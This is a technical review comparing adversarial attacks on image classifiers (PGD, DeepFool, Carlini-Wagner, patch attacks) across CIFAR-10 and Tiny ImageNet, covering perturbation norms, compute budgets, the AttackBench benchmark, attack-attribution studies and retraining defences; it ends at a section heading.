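In the experiments by Souri and colleagues, ResNet50 still classified 2.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after PGD, 7.4% after DeepFool and 79.0% after the patch attack. These figures do not rank the three attacks, because each attack ran under different rules. A gap between two results reflects the attacks themselves only if both attacks:

- solve the same problem, which is either to find the smallest perturbation or to do the most damage within a fixed budget
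- measure perturbations in the same norm and at the same size
- use the same amount of computation
- run on the same victim models and the same images

Within each dataset, all five attacks ran against the same four networks. Only PGD and the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack come close to meeting the other conditions for comparison, and only if the Carlini-Wagner attack used a fixed budget.

### The same problem

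PGD and the bounded patch attack fix a limit on how much an image can change, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack set no limit. Without one, an attacker can always succeed by replacing the image with a picture of something else, so the success rate means little and the useful result is the distance between the original and altered images.

*AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020) compared several attacks by their fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 99% for iterative gradient sign, 99% for DeepFool and 100% for Carlini-Wagner. These similar ratios don't show that the attacks are equally strong, because iterative gradient sign had a budget of 0.07, or nearly 18/255, and the other two had no limit. That budget allows a change with an L2 length of up to 3.9, while DeepFool's median L2 length on undefended CIFAR-10 networks was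 between 0.15 and 0.42 in earlier tests.

Researchers can fix this mismatch by recording, for every image, the smallest distance at which the attack succeeds. With a fixed-budget attack, they can find this distance by searching over ε.

### The same norm and size

For an image with d values, the two norms of any perturbation satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The upper limit applies when every value changes by the same amount, and the lower one when only one value changes. An L-infinity budget of ε therefore allows an L2 length of up to ε√d. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so a budget of 8/255 allows a length of up to 1.74. An 8×8 patch can change only the 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 values it covers. The table gives the largest possible L2 length in each case.

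| Region and budget | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 4/255 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| Whole image, 8/255 | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| Whole image, 16/255 | 3.48 | 6.96 |
| 8×8 patch, 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 16×16 patch, 8/255 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

At the same ε, the largest PGD perturbation therefore has four times the L2 norm of the largest 8×8 patch perturbation on CIFAR-10, and eight times on Tiny ImageNet.

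Adjusting ε until the L2 lengths match would not make the attacks equally strong either. An 8×8 patch on CIFAR-10 needs an ε of 32/255 to match the L2 length that PGD can reach at 8/255. But the patch needs 128/255 to lower the margin of a linear classifier with evenly spread weights by as much as PGD does.

A similar problem arises when comparing results across datasets. Using a limit of 8/255 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet keeps the largest change per value equal, while lowering the limit to 4/255 on Tiny ImageNet keeps the largest L2 length equal. Neither choice makes the attack equally hard to resist on both datasets, because that also depends on how close each network's decision boundaries are to its images.

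*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) accounted for image size by dividing the L2 length by √d, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. Its reference budget for ImageNet was √0.001 ≈ 0.032 on this scale, or about 8/255. For CIFAR-10, it used a plain L2 length of 1.0, which is about 4.6/255 per value. Even after correcting for image size, the ImageNet budget was about 1.75 times the CIFAR-10 budget.

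An L2 distance also only loosely limits the L-infinity distance. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 could change every value by 2.3/255 or one value by 128/255. Readers need the images or a record of both norms to tell which it was.

Measured perturbation sizes can differ widely even on the same network. Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, used ε = 0.03 for FGSM and PGD and up to 1,000 iterations for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They measured the difference between clean and attacked ImageNet images as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. The root-mean-square change, as a share of the full pixel range, is 10^(−PSNR/20). The table lists these sizes with the accuracy of the team's detector in telling clean images from attacked ones.

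| Attack | PSNR on ten sample images | Typical change per value | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.6 dB | 7.5/255 | 98.8% |
| PGD | 40.1 dB | 2.5/255 | 96.7% |
| DeepFool | 51.1 dB | 0.7/255 | 51.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 51.1 dB | 0.7/255 | 50.7% |

FGSM and PGD had the same budget, but PGD's typical perturbation was a third as large as FGSM's. The detector did no better than guessing on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the tiny perturbations. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of perturbation size. A fairer test would include DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations scaled up to the size of PGD's.

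### The same computing effort

A step of one attack can take far more computation than a step of another. The table converts the step counts in Souri and colleagues' settings into gradient computations per image, for one network and one combination of settings.

| Attack | Steps | Gradients, CIFAR-10 | Gradients, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 100 | 100 | 100 |
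| Patch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, one value of c | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DeepFool, all classes | up to 50 | up to 500 | up to 10,000 |

DeepFool usually stops long before its limit. A three-step run takes 30 gradients on CIFAR-10 and 600 on Tiny ImageNet, so on average DeepFool may take less computation than PGD on CIFAR-10 and more on Tiny ImageNet. A nine-step search over c would raise the Carlini-Wagner L2 figure to 9,000 gradients.

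Gradient counts leave out forward passes, which an attack needs to compute logits. One PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas one DeepFool step on CIFAR-10 takes one forward and ten backward passes. Counting both kinds of pass is fairer and also covers operations such as a line search, which uses only forward passes.

A large gap between two step limits may not matter. Shah and colleagues allowed DeepFool 20 times as many steps as Souri and colleagues did, but the extra steps affect only images that have not yet crossed a boundary. The gap between budgets of 0.03 and 0.07 matters much more, because PGD can change every image more under the larger budget.

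### The same networks and images

Success rates depend on which images they count. Suppose a network classifies 650 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 100 of those 650 correctly afterwards, while the other 350 stay wrong. Then:

- Robust accuracy is 100/1,000 = 10%.
- The attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues define it for untargeted attacks, is 550/650 = 85%.
- The fooling ratio of Ding and colleagues is between 55% and 90%, depending on how many of the 350 misclassified images changed from one wrong label to another.

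The three measures are close on CIFAR-10, where the networks make few mistakes, but they can differ by 35 percentage points or more on Tiny ImageNet.

How images are selected can also change the result. Shah and colleagues started with clean images that the network classified with high confidence, then kept only the adversarial examples that fooled it with good confidence. PGD examples are more likely to pass this filter than DeepFool examples, because PGD keeps raising the loss while DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary. Souri and colleagues seem to have kept every image, including those that failed to fool the network. Detection rates on the two collections are therefore not comparable, even for attacks with the same name.

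Differences between networks also weaken comparisons between datasets. Ding and colleagues attacked a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, so a difference between the two results could come from the images or the architecture. Souri and colleagues ruled out architecture by training the same four architectures on both datasets, but the networks' accuracy still differed by about 30 points between the datasets.

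### Accuracy curves

Dong and colleagues recommend replacing single numbers with two curves. They tested eight models on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, using 12 attack algorithms. They count 15 attacks because they used three of the algorithms twice, once with access to the attacked model's gradients and once with images made on another network. They used iterative gradient sign instead of PGD because the two usually perform similarly.

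The first curve plots accuracy against ε. For minimum-norm attacks, the curve comes directly from the distances. For fixed-budget attacks, the team searched for the smallest successful ε on each image, using 20 iterations per run and a step size of 0.15ε.

The table gives results for five of the CIFAR-10 models under the L-infinity versions of the two attacks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

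| Model | Median distance, iterative gradient sign | Median distance, DeepFool | Accuracy at 8/255, iterative gradient sign | Accuracy at 8/255, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.030 | 0.040 | 48.3% | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 0.037 | 0.047 | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Certified training | 0.016 | 0.015 | 34.3% | 32.9% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.008 | 0.016 | 12.2% | 28.7% |

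Here DeepFool and iterative gradient sign solve the same problem, in the same norm and on the same images. DeepFool was weaker on three of the four defended models and slightly stronger on the one with certified training. At 8/255, results on the undefended network did not distinguish the attacks, although their median distances differed. The comparison does not control for computation, since iterative gradient sign ran many times per image and DeepFool ran once.

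The accuracy curves of two defences can also cross as the budget grows. In white-box tests, TRADES was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. Dong and colleagues conclude that no single budget can establish which defence is more robust. At the common budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.031, well below the crossing, TRADES was clearly ahead, so the crossing would not change the choice between the two for perturbations of that size.

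The second curve plots accuracy against the number of iterations or queries at a fixed ε. Dong and colleagues treat a model that falls to zero accuracy after 100 iterations as more resistant than one that falls after ten. An attacker who can run 100 iterations defeats both, so the curve is arguably more useful for checking that the attack has had enough steps.

### AttackBench

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, also sets the same limit on computation for every attack. They tested 102 implementations of about twenty attacks, taken from six libraries and the original code, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. They report 815 experiments, though their breakdown by dataset adds up to 650. The benchmark does not include patches or Tiny ImageNet.

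AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It places a counter around the model, so the attack code needs no changes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the counter returns the correct label and a zero gradient, and the attack can make no further progress. Fixed-budget attacks divide their passes among ten runs at different values of ε, so PGD gets about 100 steps per run, the same number that Souri and colleagues used.

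AttackBench also saves the best adversarial image that an attack produces during its run. Many libraries return only the last image, which may be worse. Someone who builds a dataset from a library's normal output could therefore get larger perturbations than those measured in the benchmark.

#### The optimality score

The score compares an attack with an imaginary best attack, which has the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. Let A be the area under an attack's curve of accuracy against ε, A* the area for the best attack, ρ the clean accuracy, and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. Then

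optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and their best distances are 1, 3, 6 and 12, in units of 1/255. The area is the average distance, so A* is (1 + 3 + 6 + 12)/4 = 5.5, and ε₀ is 12. An attack that finds distances of 2, 3, 9 and 12 has an area of 6.5, so its score is (12 − 6.5)/(12 − 5.5), or about 85%.

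The hardest image strongly affects the score. If both attacks needed a distance of 120 for the last image instead of 12, the score would rise to 99%, even though the errors on the other images would be the same. A few very robust images can therefore make a mediocre attack look nearly optimal. The score also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes, because the smallest distance they find counts as the best even if they all overestimate the true minimum.

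#### How the attacks rank

The table gives optimality scores, as percentages, on the five CIFAR-10 models. APGD-T, the targeted form of Auto-PGD, tries several target classes and keeps the best result. DDN, the L2 attack by Rony and colleagues, adjusts the allowed distance at every step.

| Attack and library | Undefended | Certified training | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Masked gradients | Adversarial training with extra data | Average |
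|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L-infinity** | | | | | | |
| APGD-T, original code | 99.5 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 61.0 | 77.0 | 0.6 | 81.4 | 94.9 | 63.0 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.0 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 46.8 |
| **L2** | | | | | | |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
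| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

On CIFAR-10, APGD-T and ordinary Auto-PGD ranked highest in L-infinity, averaging 97.6% and 97.5%, while DDN and Auto-PGD tied in L2 at 92.9%. On ImageNet, APGD-T led in L-infinity and DDN in L2. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so its results show that searching over ε can produce distances as short as those from attacks designed to minimise distance.

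Souri and colleagues' networks had no defences, so the undefended column is the most relevant to them. In that column, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack come within three percentage points of the leading attacks. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack are far behind.

Success rates should be reported with perturbation distances, as DeepFool's results on the model with masked gradients show. The L2 version changed the label of every image but scored only 0.9%, because its perturbations were far longer than necessary. The Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack also had a 100% success rate on one adversarially trained model but scored only 0.6%. It used only about 300 of its 1,000 available steps there, so the step limit does not explain the low score.

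Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, which makes the length of a step independent of the gradient's size. Cinà and colleagues also credit step sizes that shrink during the run. Plain PGD's score suggests that shrinking steps help less in L-infinity, at least on these models.

#### Faults in the implementations

Implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. On the model trained for unseen attacks, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack scored 95.2% in the CleverHans library and 44.8% in TorchAttacks, where it stopped after an average of 230 steps. On the undefended model, DeepFool's original code averaged four forward and 24 backward passes and scored 67.2%. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) used all 2,000 passes and scored 47.9%.

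Cinà and colleagues traced some of the gaps to specific causes:

- ART's Auto-PGD makes five random starts by default, compared with one in the original. The extra starts use up the passes before the search reaches smaller budgets. In the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, this lowered the score from 90.9% to about 26%. In L-infinity, the drop was from 97.5% to 77.5%.
- Some versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner compute the gradients of two logits separately, when one backward pass through their difference would be enough.
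- TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes on certain labels, and two other attacks crash under particular conditions.
- Only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image in a batch.

They also found that the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1% on ImageNet in L-infinity, while AdvLib's version scored 97%. They noted that the two versions use different losses by default, but this probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since the same two versions scored within about two points of each other on CIFAR-10.

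The benchmark also has errors. TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended model and succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably because the network already misclassified them. By the definition of optimality, its score should be near zero, but the L2 results list it at 66.2%, one point below DeepFool. Scores for attacks with low success rates are therefore unreliable. Most of the attacks in the table above had success rates over 90%, so this problem should affect them much less.

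### Updates in 2025 and 2026

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise the AttackBench results without adding experiments. They relate the results to the European AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust, because a test based on a weak attack could approve a system that a better attack would break. They advise anyone testing a model to check the attack's code first, and they maintain a public ranking to which researchers can add new attacks. The paper repeats the drop from 90.9% to 26% without mentioning that it applies to the L1 norm, so readers could easily assume that it applies to the more common norms, where the gap is smaller.

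Scionis and colleagues argue that AttackBench wastes computation by testing attacks separately with equal limits. One attack may find small perturbations on images where another fails, and some attacks gain little after their first 100 or 200 passes. Their method combines attacks and, at each step, gives extra passes to whichever attack raises the combined optimality most per added pass. For example, it would choose a two-point increase for 200 passes over a five-point increase for 1,000.

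In the L1 norm, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on eight of 13 models with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. In L-infinity, it did so on at most ten of the 13, so AutoAttack remains a reasonable choice there.

They also propose ranking defences without choosing an ε, by measuring the gap between each model's accuracy curve and the highest accuracy that any tested model achieves at each ε. This avoids reversals such as those on ImageNet, where changing the L-infinity budget moved all ten models by at least two places in the ranking. The ranking still depends on which models are tested, since adding a stronger one changes the gap for the others.

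### A settings sheet for the five attacks

The following settings would make the five attacks comparable on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They combine the practices above with some new choices, and nobody has tested them all together.

| Attack | Settings | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 runs of 100 steps at different ε, starting at 1/255; α = ε/4; one random start per run | up to 2,000 |
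| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | the same as PGD, with the margin loss and no floor | up to 2,000 |
| Patch | the same as PGD inside the patch, starting at 16/255; 8×8 on CIFAR-10 and 16×16 on Tiny ImageNet | up to 2,000 |
| DeepFool | L2; 50 steps; overshoot 0.02; the ten classes with the highest logits | up to 550 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | κ = 0; learning rate 0.01; 5 values of c, starting at 0.01, with 200 steps each | up to 2,000 |

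All attacks should use the same saved weights for the four architectures and the same 1,000 test images per dataset, drawn at random from those that all four networks classify correctly. This gives every success rate the same denominator and prevents DeepFool from correcting mistakes the networks already make. For Tiny ImageNet, the images can come from the validation set, as in Ding and colleagues' tests. Using only correctly classified images favours easy ones, so a report should also state each network's clean accuracy. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

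**Goal.** Every attack should be untargeted, because DeepFool has no target class. Any label other than the correct one counts as a success.

The search for the smallest successful budget doubles ε until the attack succeeds and then bisects, as AttackBench does. If the images will be saved in 8 bits, only whole grey levels matter, and ten runs are enough to find the smallest successful budget up to 32/255. Six runs double the budget from 1/255 to 32/255, and four more narrow the interval between 16/255 and 32/255. This assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at larger ones. With 100 steps of size ε/4, a pixel value can cross the whole allowed range many times at any budget.

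When PGD and the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack use the same steps, any difference between their results comes from the loss. Removing the floor on the Carlini-Wagner loss keeps the attack from stopping just past the decision boundary, where rounding the pixel values could undo it.

**Patches.** Each of the two patch sizes covers 6.25% of the image in its dataset. Each image should have one random patch location, used for all networks. Starting the budget at 16/255 leaves enough runs to reach 255/255, where the patch is effectively unbounded, so one procedure covers bounded and unbounded patches. A patch of random values at the same location and budget would show how much of the effect comes from hiding part of the object.

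Restricting DeepFool to ten classes keeps the computation per step equal on the two datasets. With all 200 Tiny ImageNet classes, a limit of 2,000 passes would allow only nine steps. Running the full version on 100 images would show whether the ten-class version misses nearer decision boundaries.

The attack should search for the trade-off constant c separately on each image, changing it by factors of ten until one value fails and another succeeds. If every attempt fails, the fifth value is 100, the lower of the two that Souri and colleagues used.

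A limit of 2,000 passes allows a rough check against AttackBench, but it may be too low for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. Repeating every attack on 100 images with a limit of 20,000 passes would show whether it is. If the median distance for any attack falls by more than about 5%, the limit should rise for all of them.

For each image, the dataset file should record the label before and after the attack, both norms of the perturbation, the number of passes, and the result after rounding to 8 bits. Failed attacks should stay in the file, marked as failures. The file should also list the library and its version, because implementations differ so much.

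These settings allow direct comparisons between PGD, the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack and patches in the L-infinity norm, and between DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack in the L2 norm. Also running DeepFool's L-infinity version would connect the two groups. Between datasets, the ratio of two attacks' distances is more informative than the distances themselves. If patches need ten times PGD's ε on CIFAR-10 and five times on Tiny ImageNet, confining the attack to a patch handicaps the attacker less on Tiny ImageNet, regardless of image size.

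The whole comparison would take fewer than 40 million passes per dataset. Making the PGD images for Souri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training set alone took about 120 million passes, if the estimated mixture of settings in their data is right.

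## What stored adversarial images can and cannot show

Souri and colleagues built their attacked datasets to test whether a network can identify the attack that produced an image. Other researchers have used stored adversarial images to measure how well a defence works. Stored images are better suited to identifying attacks than to evaluating defences, because a defence changes the model while the images stay the same.

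### Naming the attack

Souri and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to sort images into six classes, one for clean images and one for each attack. One version received only the image. Another also received the true perturbation, which the team could compute from the clean original. A third received an estimate of the perturbation from REDRL (Reverse Engineering of Deceptions via Residual Learning), their own method. The table gives the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly.

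| Class | Image only, CIFAR-10 | Image only, Tiny ImageNet | True perturbation, CIFAR-10 | True perturbation, Tiny ImageNet | REDRL, CIFAR-10 | REDRL, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0 | 62.5 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.7 |
| PGD | 73.5 | 88.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 56.2 | 53.2 | 99.9 | 64.0 | 97.4 | 75.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 73.4 | 28.0 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 66.3 |
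| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 33.4 | 24.2 | 71.6 | 92.7 | 74.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch | 58.4 | 73.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| All images | 57.5 | 59.4 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 94.2 | 85.5 |

The image-only totals are less impressive than they look. The accuracies imply that patched images make up 39% of the test set and, if so, a program could score 39% by always answering "patch".

Some of the success with true perturbations is also easy to explain, because the perturbation of a clean image is zero everywhere and that of a patched image is zero outside a small square. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner L-infinity images account for 5.6 of the 5.8 percentage points of error. They make up about a fifth of the test set, and the network misclassifies 28% of them.

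### How REDRL estimates a perturbation

In practice, someone investigating an attack has only the altered image. REDRL works from that image in three steps:

1. A reconstruction network G turns the image into an estimate of the clean original. G has no connection that carries the input directly to the output, because the perturbation could pass through it.
2. REDRL subtracts this estimate from the input. The difference, called the residual, is its estimate of the perturbation.
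3. A ResNet18 receives both the image and the residual, and names the attack.

Souri and colleagues trained G and the ResNet18 together on a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_attack + 0.01 · L_pixel + 0.1 · L_feature + 1.0 · L_label

L_attack is the cross-entropy loss for classifying the attack. L_pixel is the L1 distance between G's output and the clean image, and L_feature is the distance between their features in VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet. L_label is low when a fixed image classifier assigns G's output the same label as the clean image.

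The residual accounts for most of the improvement. With only L_attack and L_pixel, accuracy was 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Adding the other two losses raised it to 94.3% and 85.6%, but did not help with every attack. On Tiny ImageNet, recognition of Carlini-Wagner L-infinity images rose from 42.9% to 57.7%, while recognition of DeepFool images fell from 87.1% to 75.3%.

Souri and colleagues suggest that REDRL does worse on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images from Tiny ImageNet because the image classifiers are less accurate on that dataset, which makes L_label less informative. This can't be the main reason. The Carlini-Wagner classes were also much harder on Tiny ImageNet without L_label, and even when the network was given the true perturbation, which does not involve G, it recognised only 64.0% of DeepFool images.

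The residual can even work better than the true perturbation, as it did for DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet. This may be because G is also trained with L_attack and so exaggerates whatever separates the classes. Or the network may label more of the ambiguous images as DeepFool, which would lower its accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner classes.

### Algorithm or settings?

Souri and colleagues conclude that each attack leaves a unique signature in its perturbations. Their experiment shows that a network can separate these five attacks at these settings, which is a narrower claim. The attacks differ in much more than their algorithms:

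- A patch changes at most a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, while PGD can change all of it.
- DeepFool usually makes very small changes, and PGD usually makes much larger ones.
- PGD's step size of 0.01 restricts each pixel value to a few possible changes if the attack starts from the clean image.

Each attack used the same settings for the training and test images, so a network could learn these differences without learning anything that would identify the attack at other settings. Budget alone does not explain the network's accuracy, since it recognises PGD almost perfectly even though PGD and the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack share the same three budgets. But their step sizes also differ, which could help the network tell them apart. It would be better to train the network on images made with one set of step sizes, step counts and budgets and test it on images made with another.

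*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) showed that a network can recognise at least one attack setting, the budget. The study used FGSM, L-infinity PGD, L2 PGD and Square Attack, which searches at random without gradients. Running each at four budgets gave sixteen classes, and a universal patch made a seventeenth. A ResNet50 identified both the attack and its budget correctly 99.4% of the time when given the true perturbation, but only 54.8% of the time when given the image alone.

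The budget of an L-infinity attack is easy to find from the true perturbation because it usually equals the largest change. But the network also separated FGSM, PGD and Square Attack at equal budgets, so their algorithms must leave different patterns. FGSM, for example, changes nearly every value by exactly ε, while PGD can change some values by less. Every PGD run used 250 steps of ε/100, so the experiment does not show whether the network would recognise PGD with ten larger steps.

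They also tried a simpler version of REDRL's approach, without a trained reconstruction network. They compressed each attacked image as a JPEG and subtracted the compressed version from the attacked image. The residual gave 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72.1% when they added four smaller, closely spaced budgets for L2 PGD. The true perturbation still gave 97.2%, so small perturbations are harder to isolate from an image than to tell apart once isolated.

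*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) had already tested whether a network could identify an attack's settings from the attacked images alone, using CIFAR-10. The network identified which of three overshoots DeepFool had used 32% to 33% of the time, no better than guessing, even though the largest overshoot made the perturbation about twice as long as the smallest. For L-infinity FGSM, it identified which of three budgets had been used about 70% of the time.

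When the task was to name the attack, the same team's network recognised 97% to 99% of L2 FGSM images but had trouble telling DeepFool from Carlini-Wagner L2, with an average accuracy on those two classes of 55% to 68%, depending on the victim model. The team tried to remove the effect of perturbation size by grouping images with similar-sized perturbations, but the mix of attacks in the groups was too uneven for the team to draw a conclusion.

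### Attacks with varied budgets and victims

In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) stored more than 180,000 attacked ImageNet images from 13 attacks on three victim models. They varied the L-infinity budget within each attack, from 1 to 16 grey levels. Their method first estimates the perturbation, then identifies the attack, and was right for 80.1% of images. An ordinary DenseNet121 given only the image was right for 73.2%.

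Recognition rates differed widely around this average. The method recognised four of the 13 "attacks" almost perfectly, but these are ordinary distortions such as blur and reduced contrast. The other nine must therefore average about 71%. Most of the confusion was among DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NewtonFool, another attack that makes very small changes. Recognition of FGSM rose from 74.9% at a budget of 2 to 94.5% at 16.

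The traces partly carry over between victim models. When Ambati and colleagues trained their method on images made against ResNet50, it scored 75.4% on other ResNet50 images, 73.6% on DenseNet121 images and 69.8% on InceptionV3 images. An image can also contain information about the victim. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023), Yao, Liu and colleagues attacked 135 convolutional networks and trained another network to infer the victim's architecture, filter size, activation function and share of zero weights. An attack classifier trained on images from only a few victims may therefore learn some of the victims' traits as well as the attack's.

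New attacks are harder to identify. When Ambati and colleagues retrained their method without some of the attacks, it placed the missing ones in the correct one of three broad families 57.2% of the time. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, a 2026 paper on network-traffic data, reports 97% accuracy across eight attacks but warns that this result applies only to attacks in the training set. Its scores were lower for both Carlini-Wagner versions than for DeepFool and PGD.

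Identifying the attacker is even harder. *SHERLOC* (2026) proves that an observed attack does not uniquely determine the attacker's parameters, because different attackers could have behaved the same way. For instance, recognising PGD would not reveal who ran it.

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that attack algorithms leave recognisable signatures in their images. Some differences between algorithms remain when the budget or victim model changes, but DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images are often hard to tell apart. None of these image experiments tests whether PGD remains recognisable when both its step size and number of steps change.

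### Do different attacks affect different layers?

Souri and colleagues also measured which parts of a victim model react most strongly to each attack. They used parameter saliency, which compares the gradients for one image with those for ordinary images. For filter k, let g_k be the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to the filter's weights. Its saliency is

s_k = |g_k − μ_k| / σ_k

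where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of g_k over the validation images.

Souri and colleagues averaged these profiles over test images whose classification had changed from correct to wrong. PGD, Carlini-Wagner L2 and patches mostly affected the final layers, while DeepFool affected the earlier ones and Carlini-Wagner L-infinity affected almost all of them. The three attacks that mostly affected the final layers had similar profiles but differed in the size of their effect. They found these patterns across all four architectures and both datasets, with some differences between the datasets.

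The patterns may depend on how far each attack pushes an image past the decision boundary. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p_y, which is about 0.5 at a two-class boundary and close to 1 far beyond it. Larger gradients can change the shape of a profile as well as its height. Suppose two filters have a mean of 1, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and gradients of 2 and 3. Both have a saliency of 1. Doubling the gradients raises the saliencies to 3 and 2.5.

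This explanation fits the grouping of the attacks. PGD and probably the patch attack keep raising the loss after the label changes. The large values of c probably pushed the Carlini-Wagner L2 images well past the decision boundary, whereas DeepFool stops just beyond it. Stopping PGD at the first wrong label and measuring saliency again would test this explanation.

The abstract of the 2024 conference version no longer mentions saliency. Souri and colleagues now describe many attacks as having a "similar downstream impact" on their victims, whereas their 2021 abstract emphasised differences. They may mean just that the attacks all cause misclassification, but the only evidence the 2024 abstract gives for signatures is that attacks can be recognised.

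### A retrained model and its old adversarial examples

A quick way to test a defence is to run the defended model on the stored images in an attacked dataset and count how many it labels correctly. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) show in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* that this count can be misleading.

They started with a VGG16 that classified 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and a ResNet that classified 72.4% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly. For each attack, they added as many adversarial images to the training set as it had clean ones and retrained the network. They then tested it on adversarial test images and attacked it again. The table gives percentages, and "Fooled" is the fooling ratio.

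| Dataset and attack | Fooled before retraining | Adversarial test images correct after retraining | Fooled by a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100 | 90.8 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 99 | 90.1 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 92.8 | 90.2 | 44.7 |
| CIFAR-10, universal perturbation | 82 | 91.1 | 13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 99 | 70–71.3 | 99 |
| Tiny ImageNet, DeepFool | 99 | 71 | 99 |
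| Tiny ImageNet, FGSM | 98 | 69.2 | 48.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, universal perturbation | 92 | 66 | 22 |

The paper's text and table give different accuracies for Carlini-Wagner on Tiny ImageNet, so this report gives a range. For the universal perturbation, a generator network produces a single pattern that is used for every image.

On CIFAR-10, the retrained network labelled 90.8% of the stored Carlini-Wagner images correctly, yet a new Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it 99% of the time. Thakur and colleagues explain that the new attack uses the gradients of the retrained network. The stored images came from the gradients of the old one, so accuracy on them measures how well attacks transfer from one model to another.

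Retraining may have had some effect despite the 99% figure, because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner L2 have no perturbation budget. The new perturbations may have been longer than the old ones, but Thakur and colleagues do not report their lengths. FGSM had a budget of 0.07, and its success rate roughly halved. That drop doesn't establish robustness to other attacks, since Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network failed completely against PGD.

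An attacker without access to a model's gradients can train a substitute model and attack that instead. Thakur and colleagues used only one attack of this general kind, the universal perturbation. Their conclusion that retraining can easily defend networks is therefore too strong, since they base it on the view that continuous access to a model's gradients is an unrealistic assumption.

### Why stored images overestimate robustness

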